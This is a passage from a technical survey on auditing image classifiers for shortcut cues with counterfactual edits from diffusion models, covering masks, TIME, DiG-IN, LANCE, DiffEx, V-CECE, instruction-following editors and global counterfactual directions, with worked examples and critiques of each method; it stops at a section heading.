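Weng and colleagues designed their mask assuming that shortcuts tend to be confined to small areas, as the pacemakers, chest drains and skin-lesion rulers in their medical tests are. The assumption fails for a colour cast, a scanner's characteristic texture or poor image quality, which can affect every pixel.

A mask based on the largest pixel changes favours compact objects. Suppose an edit to a 224 by 224 X-ray removes a pacemaker, changing 1,500 pixels by 0.8 each, and darkens the other 48,676 pixels by 0.1. The darkening amounts to about four times as much total change, but each darkened pixel scores only 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 when its change is divided by the largest one, which is below the threshold of 0.15. The mask keeps the pacemaker's removal and restores the original brightness almost everywhere else. If the edit had only darkened the image, every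 pixel would have scored 1 and the mask would have covered everything. A widespread cue is therefore most likely to be left out of the mask when a compact object changes along with it.

MaskDiME and CLEAR limit the edit to a set share of the image, so they would cut off a widespread change even if it occurred alone. CLEAR also keeps only one connected area, which could drop one of two separate cues. Both methods use a larger share for age than for smiles. This is reasonable when researchers know that ageing affects more of the face, but auditors don't know in advance how large the cue is.

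When Jeanneret and colleagues used ACE to edit ImageNet zebras towards sorrel horses, some edits added a stable-like background as well as a brown coat. A mask confining the edit to the animal would have prevented the background change, a possible sign that the classifier uses the background as a shortcut.

The auditor should first run the edit without a mask, then make one image with only the changes inside the proposed mask and another with only those outside it. Suppose the heart-disease classifier gives 90% for the original X-ray and 20% for the full edit. If the inside changes alone give 25% and the outside changes alone give 88%, the mask would exclude little of what changed the prediction. If they give 60% and 50%, it would exclude a large part. Pasting the changes into the original can leave seams that disturb the classifier, so the auditor should soften the mask's edge and check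 that the result doesn't depend on its exact position.

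## Letting the classifier choose the edit in a text-to-image model

DiME, ACE and FastDiME need a diffusion model trained on images similar to those in the audit, and training one can take days. Stable Diffusion is already trained on a huge collection of captioned images, so it can draw faces, birds, cars and street scenes without further training. It is less reliable on specialised images such as chest X-rays, so RoentMod uses an adapted version.

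LDCE uses Stable Diffusion's prompt only to filter the classifier's gradient. TIME and DiG-IN edit the image by adjusting the vectors that represent the prompt. They use the audited classifier's output to make these adjustments, so nobody writes an instruction such as "remove the pacemaker".

### TIME: learning words from predictions

Stable Diffusion's text encoder first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token (a word or part of a word). Textual inversion adds a new token and learns its embedding from example images. The algorithm adds noise to an image, gives the denoising network a prompt containing the new token, and adjusts the embedding to reduce the usual training loss. The network's weights stay fixed, so the embedding has to capture whatever helps the network recover those images.

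Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, built TIME on this technique. It has four steps:

1. Learn a context token from all the classifier's training images, with the prompt "A [context] picture". This captures their general look, such as a face in the centre.
2. Sort the same images by the classifier's predictions. For each class, learn a token from the images in its group, with the prompt "A [context] image with a [class]".
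3. Invert the photograph with EDICT, using the prompt for its predicted class, and stop partway to full noise.
4. Denoise the result using the prompt for the target class.

TIME uses the classifier only to sort the training images and to check whether each finished edit flips the prediction. It doesn't need the classifier's gradients or weights, so an auditor can use it on a classifier available only through a web service.

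A class token can pick up a shortcut that nobody has named. If the hospital's classifier relies on pacemakers, nearly all the X-rays it labels "heart disease" will show one. The token for that class will probably represent pacemakers as well as hearts, and switching to the "no heart disease" token should remove the pacemaker.

Many photographs hardly changed when Jeanneret and colleagues switched the tokens, so they altered classifier-free guidance to compare the target prompt with the source prompt instead of with an empty one:

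guess used = (1 + w) · guess with target prompt − w · guess with source prompt

Suppose the target prompt gives a noise prediction of 1.0 for the pixel in the earlier examples, and the source prompt gives 0.9. At w = 4 the formula returns 5 × 1.0 − 4 × 0.9 = 1.4, and the denoised estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

In a test on 1,000 faces, this guidance raised the flip rate for smiles from 75.9% to 92.9%, but similarity to the original face fell from 0.77 to 0.67. When Jeanneret and colleagues cut the inversion steps from 35 to 30, the new guidance gave a flip rate of 74.0% and a similarity of 0.77, almost the same as ordinary guidance with 35 steps. The new guidance therefore saves computation but doesn't seem to give a better trade-off between flip rate and similarity.

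### How TIME compares with gradient methods

TIME did well on smiles and less well on age. The table gives results for CelebA-HQ on the same measures as the earlier comparison of masked methods. "Same person" is the percentage of edits that a face-recognition network still matches to the original.

| Edit | Method | Flip rate | Similarity | Attributes changed | Same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
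| Smile | DiME | 97.0 | 0.67 | 2.63 | 96.7 |
| Smile | ACE | 95.0 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 100.0 |
| Smile | TIME | 97.1 | 0.79 | 2.97 | 96.6 |
| Age | DiME | 97.0 | 0.66 | 2.10 | 95.0 |
| Age | ACE | 95.0 | 0.81 | 1.53 | 99.6 |
| Age | TIME | 89.9 | 0.63 | 4.19 | 79.3 |

TIME reached these flip rates by trying again when an edit didn't flip the prediction. For smiles, it starts with 25 of 50 inversion steps and retries with up to 35 steps and stronger guidance. Photographs whose predictions flip easily therefore get smaller edits.

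Sobieski and Biecek (*Global Counterfactual Directions*, 2024) ran TIME on the lower-resolution CelebA faces and got lower flip rates, 89.9% for smiles and 84.3% for age. They point out that predictions carry much less information than gradients, so it is hard to change only the relevant parts of an image using predictions alone.

This weakness is most obvious in street scenes, where a classifier predicts whether a car should stop or move forward. TIME changed most of the picture but flipped only 81.8% of these predictions, compared with 99.9% for ACE. Similarity between the original and edited images, measured with a general-purpose image network, was 0.77 for TIME and 0.997 for ACE, where 1 means no measured difference. TIME's edits still offered some clues. One edit from "stop" to "move forward" removed red lights and added motion blur, though an auditor would have to test each change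 separately.

TIME took at most 45 seconds per edit, compared with 62 seconds for ACE and 163 for DiME on the same computers. These times exclude training the tokens, which takes hours but happens only once per classifier.

The need for training images is a bigger obstacle. Jeanneret and colleagues learned the tokens from the classifier's complete training set, but an outside auditor who can only query a hospital's classifier is unlikely to have its patients' X-rays. Other X-rays of the same kind might work, since TIME doesn't use the labels. Sobieski and Biecek avoid the problem with a method that also needs only the classifier's predictions. It learns from a single image how to change its predictions for most images in a dataset.

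### DiG-IN: optimising the generator's inputs

DiG-IN, by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, needs no training images but does need the classifier's gradients. Because DDIM sampling has no random steps, a computer can calculate how each of the generator's inputs affects the classifier's prediction and adjust the inputs accordingly. The objective is

maximise log p(c | x′) − d(x′, x)

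where p(c | x′) is the probability that the classifier gives the target class c for the edited image x′, and d measures changes to the background. DiG-IN adjusts three inputs: the starting latent, the prompt's vectors and the null text's vectors. The prompt and the null text each have a separate set of vectors for every denoising step.

To prepare a starting point, DiG-IN uses a captioning model to describe the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach", and null-text inversion to find inputs that reproduce the photograph. It then replaces "dog" in the caption with the target class, "cat", and reuses the original attention maps to preserve the layout, as in prompt-to-prompt editing.

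Changing the word is often not enough. In one example, DiG-IN edited a photograph of a Walker hound towards another breed, the redbone. The classifier gave redbone a probability of 0.00 after the word change and 0.99 after optimisation.

Each of the 20 rounds of optimisation runs all 20 denoising steps, decodes the image, computes the objective and backpropagates through the whole process. To save memory, DiG-IN uses gradient checkpointing, which recomputes intermediate results when needed instead of storing them all. This gives exact gradients but requires extra computation.

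The vectors for the prompt and null text contain more than two million adjustable numbers, compared with 786,432 in the image itself. This search space is too large to prevent adversarial edits, so DiG-IN relies on the generator to turn the numbers into natural-looking images. As a further safeguard, it averages the classifier's loss over randomly cropped copies of the image with a little added noise. In an example from Augustin and colleagues, averaging over such copies concentrated the gradient on the bird in the photograph instead of scattering it across the image.

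### Protecting the background

An ordinary distance penalty treats a change to the object and a change to the background alike. DiG-IN penalises only the background, so that the object can change colour or shape:

d(x′, x) = w₁ · ‖(1 − m) · (latent of x′ − latent of x)‖² + w₂ · ‖(1 − m) · (x′ − x)‖²

The mask m is close to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and the latent term uses a smaller copy of it. DiG-IN uses the attention maps to find where the original class name acts on the image, picks five points there, and gives them to a segmentation model that outlines the object. A change of 0.2 in a background pixel adds 0.04 · w₂ to the penalty, while the same change on the object adds almost nothing.

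Like a mask that confines the edit to the object, this penalty can hide a shortcut in the background. Augustin and colleagues solve this problem by reversing the mask when they study single neurons in a classifier. They hold the object nearly fixed and change the background to make one neuron more or less active. For a neuron linked to the class "fiddler crab", the edits added or removed sand, and the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. DiG-IN can also generate images on which two classifiers disagree, which revealed that one classifier labelled plain waffles as "waffle iron".

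### What people thought of the edits

Augustin and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to compare DiG-IN's edits with those of DVCE. Each volunteer saw up to 30 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs, each shown with one edit from each method, in random order, and four real examples of the target class. The volunteers preferred DiG-IN's edit in 59.5% of comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They judged 76.0% of DiG-IN's edits realistic, compared with 40.4% of DVCE's.

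The study left out photographs for which either method failed to reach a target probability of 0.8, so the results describe the quality of successful edits, not how often DiG-IN succeeds. The questions were about whether an edit looked realistic, showed features of the target class and changed mainly the object. An edit could do well on all three even if its features came from Stable Diffusion and did not affect the classifier's output.

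### Access, cost and outside influences

| | TIME | DiG-IN |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the classifier | Predictions | Weights, to compute gradients |
| Images needed | The classifier's training images | Only the photograph |
| Preparation for a new classifier | Hours of token training | None |
| Work for each edit | Inversion and denoising, with a few attempts | Null-text inversion, then 20 rounds of 20 denoising steps with backpropagation |
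| Main outside influence | Features that accompany a class in the training images | What Stable Diffusion associates with the class name |

DiG-IN is more convenient for editing a few photographs when the classifier's weights are available. Augustin and colleagues used the same DiG-IN settings for ImageNet objects, birds, cars, food and faces. TIME's preparation is worthwhile for many photographs, and TIME is the only one of the two that works when the weights are unavailable.

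Both methods' edits depend on more than the classifier. Zeng and colleagues left TIME out of their comparison because text-guided methods use information beyond the audited classifier. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Back to the Feature* that DiG-IN's prompt names the target class, so its edits also reflect what Stable Diffusion learned about that name. Their own method edits videos by optimising only the starting noise, and it uses no class name. But they fine-tune the video generator on footage similar to the classifier's data, so the generator can still contribute features to the edits.

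One of DiG-IN's failures shows how much the class name matters. Stable Diffusion does not associate the word "Clumber" with a breed of dog, so changing the word to "Clumber" produced a person. The optimisation restored the background but could not create the dog. DiG-IN also edited the same photographs for four ImageNet classifiers and found that the choice of classifier could strongly affect the result. The classifier's gradient therefore contributes to the edits, but it is limited by what Stable Diffusion generates from the class name.

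An auditor can partly separate the two influences by saving the image after the word change and comparing it with the finished edit. Features that appear only in the finished edit come from the optimisation, while those already present after the word change may have nothing to do with the classifier.

### Does a token describe the classifier or the dataset?

The doubt about TIME is more serious, because it learns its tokens from whole images and its loss doesn't isolate what the classifier used. Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, learn similar tokens for land birds and water birds, which mostly appear in front of matching backgrounds. They use a mask so that the token redraws the bird and leaves the background unchanged. TIME has no such mask, and an auditor wouldn't know where to put one without already suspecting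 a cue.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays, 500 of them with enlarged hearts. Pacemakers appear in 450 of those 500 and in 50 of the others. One classifier predicts heart disease from heart size alone, and another predicts it from pacemakers alone. Each puts 500 images in its "heart disease" group, and 90% of each group has both features. The groups share those 450 images, so their tokens would be very similar. For both classifiers, TIME would probably shrink the heart and remove the pacemaker, and both predictions would flip.

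An experiment could test this by training one classifier to rely on heart size and another to rely on pacemakers, then running TIME on both with the same photographs and settings. If TIME's edits reflect what the classifier relies on, pacemakers should disappear much more often in edits for the pacemaker classifier. If they disappear about equally often for both, the tokens describe the dataset rather than the classifier.

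For an existing classifier, the auditor could learn a second set of tokens from images sorted by their true labels. If these tokens produce the same edits, the edits are not evidence of which cues the classifier uses. This test is hard to pass when the classifier is accurate. At 95% accuracy, the predicted and true labels differ on only 5% of the images, so the two sets of tokens are learned from almost the same data. The more accurate the classifier is on the images used for the tokens, the less an auditor can learn from TIME about how it reaches its predictions.

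Balancing the images would help. If the auditor had 250 X-rays of each combination of normal or enlarged heart, with or without a pacemaker, the heart-size classifier would sort equal numbers of X-rays with pacemakers into both groups. The tokens learned from those groups should then not differ in pacemakers. But the auditor would need to suspect beforehand that pacemakers were a problem to assemble such a collection.

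Another remedy is to learn the token from the classifier's response to generated images. *Instructing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Classifier-Guided Semantic Optimization* does this for image editing, with one embedding for each value of an attribute. *Discriminative Class Tokens for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) learns class tokens with a classifier's guidance, without access to the classifier's training data. With an ImageNet classifier, 55% of the images generated for "American lobster" showed the lobster as food with a plate, and 95% of those for "horizontal bar" included an athlete. The classifier may well rely on plates and athletes, but Stable Diffusion could also draw them from the class names alone. Generating images without the classifier's guidance would show how often that happens.

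## Editing attributes named in words

In an attribute edit, a person or a language model chooses the change in words, whereas TIME and DiG-IN let the classifier's output shape the edit. The true label should stay the same after an attribute edit, so a flipped prediction suggests a fault in the classifier. For example, if replacing the huskies with schnauzers in a photograph of a dog sled lowers the probability of "dog sled", the classifier is sensitive to the dogs' breed, which is irrelevant to the label.

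This reasoning holds only if the label is still correct for the edited photograph and the edit changed nothing else relevant. Both conditions fail often enough to affect the results.

### LANCE on a dog sled

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, automated the whole test, so that nobody has to think of the attributes beforehand. For the dog-sled photograph, their method works roughly like this:

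1. A captioning model describes the photograph in at least 20 words, for instance as huskies pulling a sled through snow.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, the object, the background, an adjective or the domain (such as "photo" to "painting"). Here it replaces the huskies with schnauzers.
3. A text-comparison model rejects the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the label "dog sled", or to the words they replace.
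4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, using null-text inversion and prompt-to-prompt editing.
5. A filter rejects the edited image if it does not match the change in the caption.
6. The audited classifier predicts a class for the original and for the edited image.

The filter in step 5 uses CLIP, a network that gives an image and a fitting caption similar vectors. Write I and I′ for the vectors of the original and edited images, and T and T′ for those of the two captions. The filter measures whether the image and the caption changed in the same direction:

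agreement = (I′ − I) · (T′ − T) / (‖I′ − I‖ · ‖T′ − T‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two changes. If the image changes by (0.3, 0.1) and the caption by (0.2, 0.2), the cosine is 0.89. LANCE keeps edits above 0.2, which allows angles up to 78°. Prabhu and colleagues print the formula as 1 minus this cosine, which is presumably a slip because it would keep the worst edits. The edited image must also match the new caption better than the old one. These rules check that the requested change happened, but an image could still pass if the sled has changed too.

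LANCE reports two measures:

accuracy change = accuracy on edited images − accuracy on original images

confidence change = | p(label | original) − p(label | edited) |

If the probability of "dog sled" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the confidence change is 0.3, even though the prediction may not flip. Because this is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell, and random fluctuations never cancel in the average. A rise of 0.1 on one photograph and a fall of 0.1 on another average to 0.1. An auditor should therefore compare the average with the confidence change for unedited reconstructions.

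### What the accuracy drop measured

Prabhu and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely heavily on context. After filtering, they had 781 edited images. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "random word" column comes from a simpler version that replaces a random word in the caption.

| Classifier | Original | Reconstructed, unedited | Random word | LANCE |
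|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 78.8 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.4 | 85.4 | 81.9 | 79.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| CLIP | 56.3 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 48.3 |

These figures are dated, because all four classifiers had appeared by 2022 and the editor was Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the test's design and weaknesses are still instructive.

The reconstructions rule out inversion as the cause of the drops, which range from 4.2 to 8.0 points, but wrong labels could still contribute. Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people about 50 edited images, and the original label was still plausible in 95% of cases. In the other 5%, a classifier that abandons the original label is right, but LANCE counts this as an error. If ResNet-50 would otherwise have recognised those images at its usual rate, it could lose 0.05 × 79.9 = 4.0 points this way, about two thirds of its drop of 5.8. The same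 calculation gives 4.3 of 6.4 points for ViT-B, 2.8 of 8.0 for CLIP, and 4.3 for ConvNeXt, enough to explain its whole drop of 4.2. These estimates are pessimistic, because a classifier may keep predicting the old label. But with only 50 images sampled, the true share of wrong labels could be well above 5%.

The two accuracies were also measured on different mixtures of classes. Many more edits passed the filters for "swimming cap" than for "hockey puck", and the edited swimming caps were among the hardest images for all the classifiers. A classifier that is right on 90% of one class and 60% of another has an accuracy of 75% on an equal mixture, but 69% if the first class makes up only 30% of the images, even if the edits have no effect. Comparing each edited image with its own original would be fairer. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the difference between two accuracies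 has a standard error of two to three points with sets of this size.

CLIP had the largest drop, but the filter was also based on CLIP and may have favoured images whose CLIP vectors changed a lot. Those images are the most likely to change CLIP's prediction.

Background edits changed classifier confidence the most on average, followed by domain edits. People found the label plausible in 93% of both kinds of edit, compared with 99% of adjective edits. They also rated background edits the least successful, at 3.3 out of 5, because these edits sometimes altered the wrong part of the image. Some of the extra sensitivity to backgrounds may therefore come from worse edits.

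The findings about single classes are more useful to an auditor. Prabhu and colleagues grouped the edits of each class by their wording and looked for the groups with the largest confidence changes. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" depended on the breed, in "howler monkey" on the background colour, and in "seat belt" on the type of vehicle. The dog-sled result held even when the new dogs were of another popular sledding breed, so the effect can't be due only to schnauzers being unusual sled dogs. One group of edits for "sunglasses" turned photographs into paintings. When they made the same change in all 15 classes, accuracy fell in 14, so the weakness with paintings is general and needn't involve a shortcut.

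### Ranking a list of attributes

LANCE makes scattered edits and looks for patterns afterwards. DiffEx, by Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2025), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, begins with a list of attributes and applies each one to the same set of photographs. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, receives a few example images and writes the list as a hierarchy. For birds, "beak" leads to "beak shape", which leads to "hooked" or "curved". An editing tool called LEDITS++ then makes the changes with Stable Diffusion XL. The influence of an attribute s on class y is

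I(s) = | average score for y after adding s − average score for y before |

Testing every combination would take too many edits, so DiffEx keeps only the most influential groups at each level, expands those, and drops any addition that does not increase influence. An influential attribute can therefore go untested if it belongs to a less influential group.

DiffEx averages the score changes and then takes the absolute value, whereas LANCE takes the absolute value of each change before averaging. If a collar raises the score for "dog" by 2 on half the photographs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, DiffEx gives the collar an influence of 0, and LANCE's method would give a change of 2. Reporting the spread of the changes alongside their average would show that the collar raises the score on some photographs and lowers it on others.

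In Kazimi and colleagues' tests, adding a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier much more likely to predict "dog". That looks like a shortcut, because a cat with a collar is still a cat. Most of the other attributes on DiffEx's lists can be legitimate grounds for a prediction. A hooked beak can indicate another species, and adding signs of glaucoma to a retinal scan should change a diagnosis. DiffEx ranks attributes only by influence, so the auditor has to decide which ones should be irrelevant.

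People picked the attribute that mattered to a bird classifier 88.4% of the time with DiffEx's output, 76.5% with StylEx, the method of *Explaining in Style*, and 53% with heat maps. But DiffEx's edits did not fully avoid unrelated changes. In a study in the 2024 version of *Explaining in Diffusion*, 50 participants rated them on this at an average of 3.2 out of 5 for both birds and faces. The influence score assigns the whole change in prediction to the named attribute, including any part caused by unrelated changes.

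### Planning the edits before making an image

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses words for target-class edits and works out the full set of edits before changing any pixels. Every photograph in the dataset comes with a list of the objects in it. If the classifier labels a street scene "stop", V-CECE finds the photograph labelled "move" whose list is most similar. It then computes the set of object insertions, deletions and replacements with the lowest total weight that turns one list into the other. The weight of a replacement is the length of the path between the two objects in WordNet, a network of word meanings.

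Suppose the first list is "car, person" and the second is "bus". If replacing the car with a bus scores 2 and deleting the person scores 8, the total is 10. If replacing the person with a bus scores 12 and deleting the car scores 9, the total is 21. A matching algorithm finds the edits with the lower total. V-CECE then makes these edits one at a time, using Stable Diffusion to repaint the masked object, and stops when the prediction flips.

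Spanos and colleagues write that the full set of edits is guaranteed to change the prediction, but this holds only for a classifier whose sole input is the list of objects. A real classifier receives a repainted photograph, which has the same objects as the "move" photograph but differs from it in other ways. For DenseNet, a conventional image classifier, the edits changed only 85% to 89% of predictions, depending on their order.

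Volunteers who saw the edits in sequence thought the label should change after 2.2 edits on average, but DenseNet's prediction changed after 5.2. In one example, the first edit removed the car blocking the road. Volunteers thought the label should change at that point, and the prediction of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model used as a classifier, did change. DenseNet's prediction changed only after six edits, which had also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that DenseNet doesn't use concepts as people do. The example suggests that DenseNet relied on something besides the car. However, the volunteers found visible faults in about 40% of DenseNet's edited images, so accumulated faults may have caused some of the late changes.

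The edits can also suggest that a classifier relies on shortcuts. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, the most common edits that changed the prediction from "stop" to "move" included removing vegetation. Spanos and colleagues take this as a sign that the model wrongly links roadside plants with stopping. To confirm this, an auditor would remove only the plants, leave the cars and pedestrians in place, and see whether the prediction changes.

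### Editors that follow instructions

Newer editors accept a command, such as "replace the seagulls with pigeons", and need no caption of the original image. Many audits that use these editors on real photographs test vision-language models that answer questions, but their editing methods would also work for classifiers.

*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) audits classifiers with InstructPix2Pix, an early editor of this type. It changes the apparent sex of people in photographs of faces and measures how often the classifier's prediction stays the same. The edits are filtered based on ten attributes. One of these is makeup, which the guidelines allow to change so that fewer images are thrown out. However, a classifier that responds to lipstick would then appear to respond to sex.

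*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) uses an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose which attributes to test. The agent proposes an attribute, generates and edits images to test it, and revises its proposal. It concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, uses crosswalks to find pedestrians. The agent checks its conclusions by generating new images with and without the attribute. An edit keeps the same teacher, but new images of teachers differ in many ways besides the room, so this check can show only the attribute's average effect.

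Recent audits have put more effort into rejecting bad edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits photographs with FLUX.2 and Gemini Image. A program outlines the named object and requires enough change inside the outline and little outside it. *SafetyPairs* (2025) checks content instead of pixels: a vision-language model answers yes-or-no questions about the facts that should have stayed the same. In one case this caught an editor that had needlessly altered a flag. (The edits in *SafetyPairs* turn unsafe images into safe ones, so the label should change, but the same questions would suit attribute edits.)

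An instruction-following editor may also redraw parts of a photograph regardless of the instruction. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) therefore includes a control that instructs Qwen-Image-Edit to preserve the content. A stricter control makes an equally large but irrelevant change. For example, to test whether a classifier relies on the water behind a bird, an auditor could compare the effect of replacing a lake with a forest to the effect of replacing it with another lake. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, requires such a comparison for photographs chosen because the classifier's confidence was very high or very low, since any large edit tends to shift those predictions.

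Automatic checks make mistakes, and Alavi analyses their effect. A false accept is an edit that passes the check although it altered the content that decides the label. Let q be the share of accepted edits that change the prediction, and δ the share that are false accepts. The false accepts may all have changed the prediction or none of them may have, so the share of valid edits that changed it lies between

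(q − δ) / (1 − δ)  and  q / (1 − δ)

With q = 20% and δ = 5%, the range is 15.8% to 21.1%, and the classifier is clearly sensitive to the attribute. With q = 6% and the same δ, the range is 1.1% to 6.3%, and nearly all the changes could come from bad edits. Alavi uses the upper limit to guarantee that a classifier makes few errors, but an auditor who claims that a classifier uses a shortcut needs the lower limit.

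To estimate δ, a person has to inspect a random sample of accepted edits. Even if all 50 edits in a sample are valid, the true rate of false accepts could be almost 6% at 95% confidence.

### Edits that bring a second change

An edit can keep the label valid and still mislead, because the generator adds whatever usually accompanies a word. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard", Stable Diffusion also altered the person's perceived gender and made the body muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered their perceived race, and "stylish" added makeup. In another image, labeled "miniskirt", changing "woman" to "middle-aged woman" altered her clothes as well as her age. A drop in the probability of "miniskirt" would look like age bias, when the classifier may have responded to a different skirt.

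More exact wording, such as "female lifeguard", can prevent some of this by specifying what should stay the same. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instructs the editor to change only the face and to keep the person's age, expression and surroundings. The edited face may then not match the body and clothes, so the audit separates edits that keep the person's original gender from edits that swap it. If an effect appears only in the swaps, the mismatch could be the cause.

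Medical images show the same problem, and most people can't see it by eye. In an example from *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), existing editors that added fluid in the lungs to a chest X-ray also changed the patient's age and race, as other classifiers predicted them. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, measured such changes on 1,000 X-rays while adding or removing fluid around the lungs. Separate classifiers judged the results, in percent:

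| Editor | Fluid as requested | Sex preserved | Camera view preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, words only | 77.6 | 68.0 | 74.8 |
| RadEdit, with a mask | 56.6 | 97.2 | 99.5 |
| RadEdit, with recorded variables instead of words | 68.2 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

The editor that used only a prompt made the requested change most often, but it also changed the patient's apparent sex in about a third of the images. The mask prevented most of these unwanted changes but made the requested change less often. SDXL and RadEdit are different generators, so the mask doesn't account for the whole gap. Xing and colleagues (last row) replaced the prompt with separate inputs for fluid, sex, age and view, so an auditor can change one and explicitly hold the others fixed. This requires training data with those variables recorded.

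If an edit still makes unrequested changes, the auditor can at least measure them. Cooke and colleagues added single findings to normal X-rays and tested four existing classifiers, which generally also raised their predictions for other findings. They took this as evidence of shortcuts, although the edits also enlarged some hearts, which probably justified some of the higher predictions. For a classifier they trained themselves, they used a better standard, comparing its predictions with how often radiologists saw a second finding in the edited images. By that standard, the classifier still predicted pneumonia too often when the edit added a lung mass.

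### What words leave out

Edits specified in words can test only the cues that a person or model has named. LANCE starts from a caption, and captions describe what stands out. A captioning model may well describe an X-ray without mentioning a small hospital tag in the corner, and the language model is then unlikely to produce an edit that removes it. DiffEx's vision-language model can list attributes that no caption mentions, but it relies on a few example images and its general knowledge, so it could miss a cue specific to one hospital's data.

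A word can also be too broad. In DiffEx's tests, an age classifier rated faces as considerably older with a Balbo beard than with a full beard. An auditor who tested only "beard" would get whichever style the generator tends to produce, and might underestimate the effect.

The fine detail that latent models lose can also affect a classifier's scores. *PRISM* (2025), which edits medical images with prompts, ran a classifier on its reconstructions and found that the scores barely changed, although small text in the images had become garbled. But the scores of a classifier that relied on that text would have changed with every edit, whatever the prompt named.

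Some cues, such as the grain of a particular scanner, have no everyday name. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge that language may not be able to express such abstract changes. An ordinary image filter that adds or removes the grain would make a more precise edit than a prompt.

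## Directions that flip predictions across a whole dataset

Some generators store the main content of an image in a short vector called the semantic code. If the same change to the codes of many images flips the classifier's predictions for most of them, that change is a global direction. Because the direction is a list of numbers, it can describe a cue that has no everyday name.

Such a direction would be useful because individual edits don't show how the classifier behaves in general. Suppose the hospital edits 1,000 X-rays towards "no heart disease", and 600 of the edits remove a pacemaker, 300 shrink the heart and 100 do something else. The search returns only one of several possible edits for each X-ray, so pacemaker removal may be the most common because the search finds it most easily. Someone also has to inspect and sort all 1,000 edits. With a global direction, the auditor makes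 the same change to every code and counts the flips. If the direction removed only pacemakers, a flip rate of 90% would be strong evidence about how the classifier treats the whole dataset.

StylEx searched for such directions in an older type of generator, but training that generator required access to the classifier's weights. More recent methods use a diffusion autoencoder and need only the classifier's outputs.

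### A short code and a noise map

*Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) added an encoder to an ordinary diffusion model. The encoder turns an image into a code of 512 numbers, which the noise predictor receives as an extra input at every step. The two networks are trained together on the usual noise-prediction loss. Noise is easier to predict when the code contains information about the image, such as that it shows a bearded man facing left, so the encoder learns to store that kind of information.

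The code is too short to store fine details such as individual strands of hair. DDIM inversion takes the code as an input and computes a noise map, as large as the image, that holds the remaining detail. To edit a photograph, the auditor changes the code, keeps the noise map and runs the denoising steps.

Preechakul and colleagues tested this division on 30,000 portraits. Reconstructions from both parts had a structural similarity to the originals of 0.991, where 1 means identical. Keeping the code but using random noise lowered the similarity to 0.677, although the faces still looked much like the originals. Changing the noise altered details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth, whereas changing the code produced a different person.

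An edit to the code can change only what the code controls. A small hospital tag might well be encoded in the noise map instead, and it would then remain in the image after every edit, even if the classifier relied on it.

Preechakul and colleagues also found directions for named attributes. They trained a linear classifier to separate the codes of smiling and unsmiling faces, then moved other codes along its weight vector to add or remove a smile. Those directions come from the dataset's labels, so they give no information about an audited classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations for Medical Image Classification and Regression using Diffusion Autoencoder* (Atad, Schinz and colleagues, 2024) applied this type of generator to medical images.

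### Finding a direction from one image

Sobieski and Biecek look for directions that belong to a particular classifier. Their method, Global Counterfactual Directions, learns them from a single source image:

1. Encode the source image and keep its noise map fixed.
2. Add random changes to the code and generate an image from each changed code.
3. Record the classifier's score for each image and its perceptual distance from the source.
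4. Train a small proxy network with five layers to predict both values from the code.
5. Add the predicted score and the weighted distance, and compute the gradient of this sum at the source code. This gradient is the g-direction.
6. For every other image, try 128 step sizes against the gradient and keep the edit with the lowest sum of score and distance.

About 8,000 generated images were enough to train the proxy, and 1,000 worked nearly as well.

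This procedure can separate cues that occur together, whereas TIME's tokens can mix them. The auditor queries the classifier on many random variations of one image. If some variations remove a pacemaker without shrinking the heart, the auditor can tell from the scores which of the two the classifier uses. This doesn't work if the generator always changes both together.

One gradient gives only one direction. To find more, Sobieski and Biecek compute the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the proxy's loss curves, and take its eigenvectors, which they call h-directions. Suppose the code had only two numbers, a and b, measured from the source, and the loss were a − 2b². The gradient at the source is (1, 0), so the g-direction changes only a. But moving b by 1 in either direction lowers the loss by 2, and the h-directions include this change because (0, 1) is the eigenvector with the largest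 curvature.

The method ranks the eigenvectors by the absolute value of their curvature. Since the loss includes the distance from the source, which grows in every direction, a high-ranking h-direction may simply alter the image a lot. Each direction therefore needs its own test on the classifier.

### High flip rates

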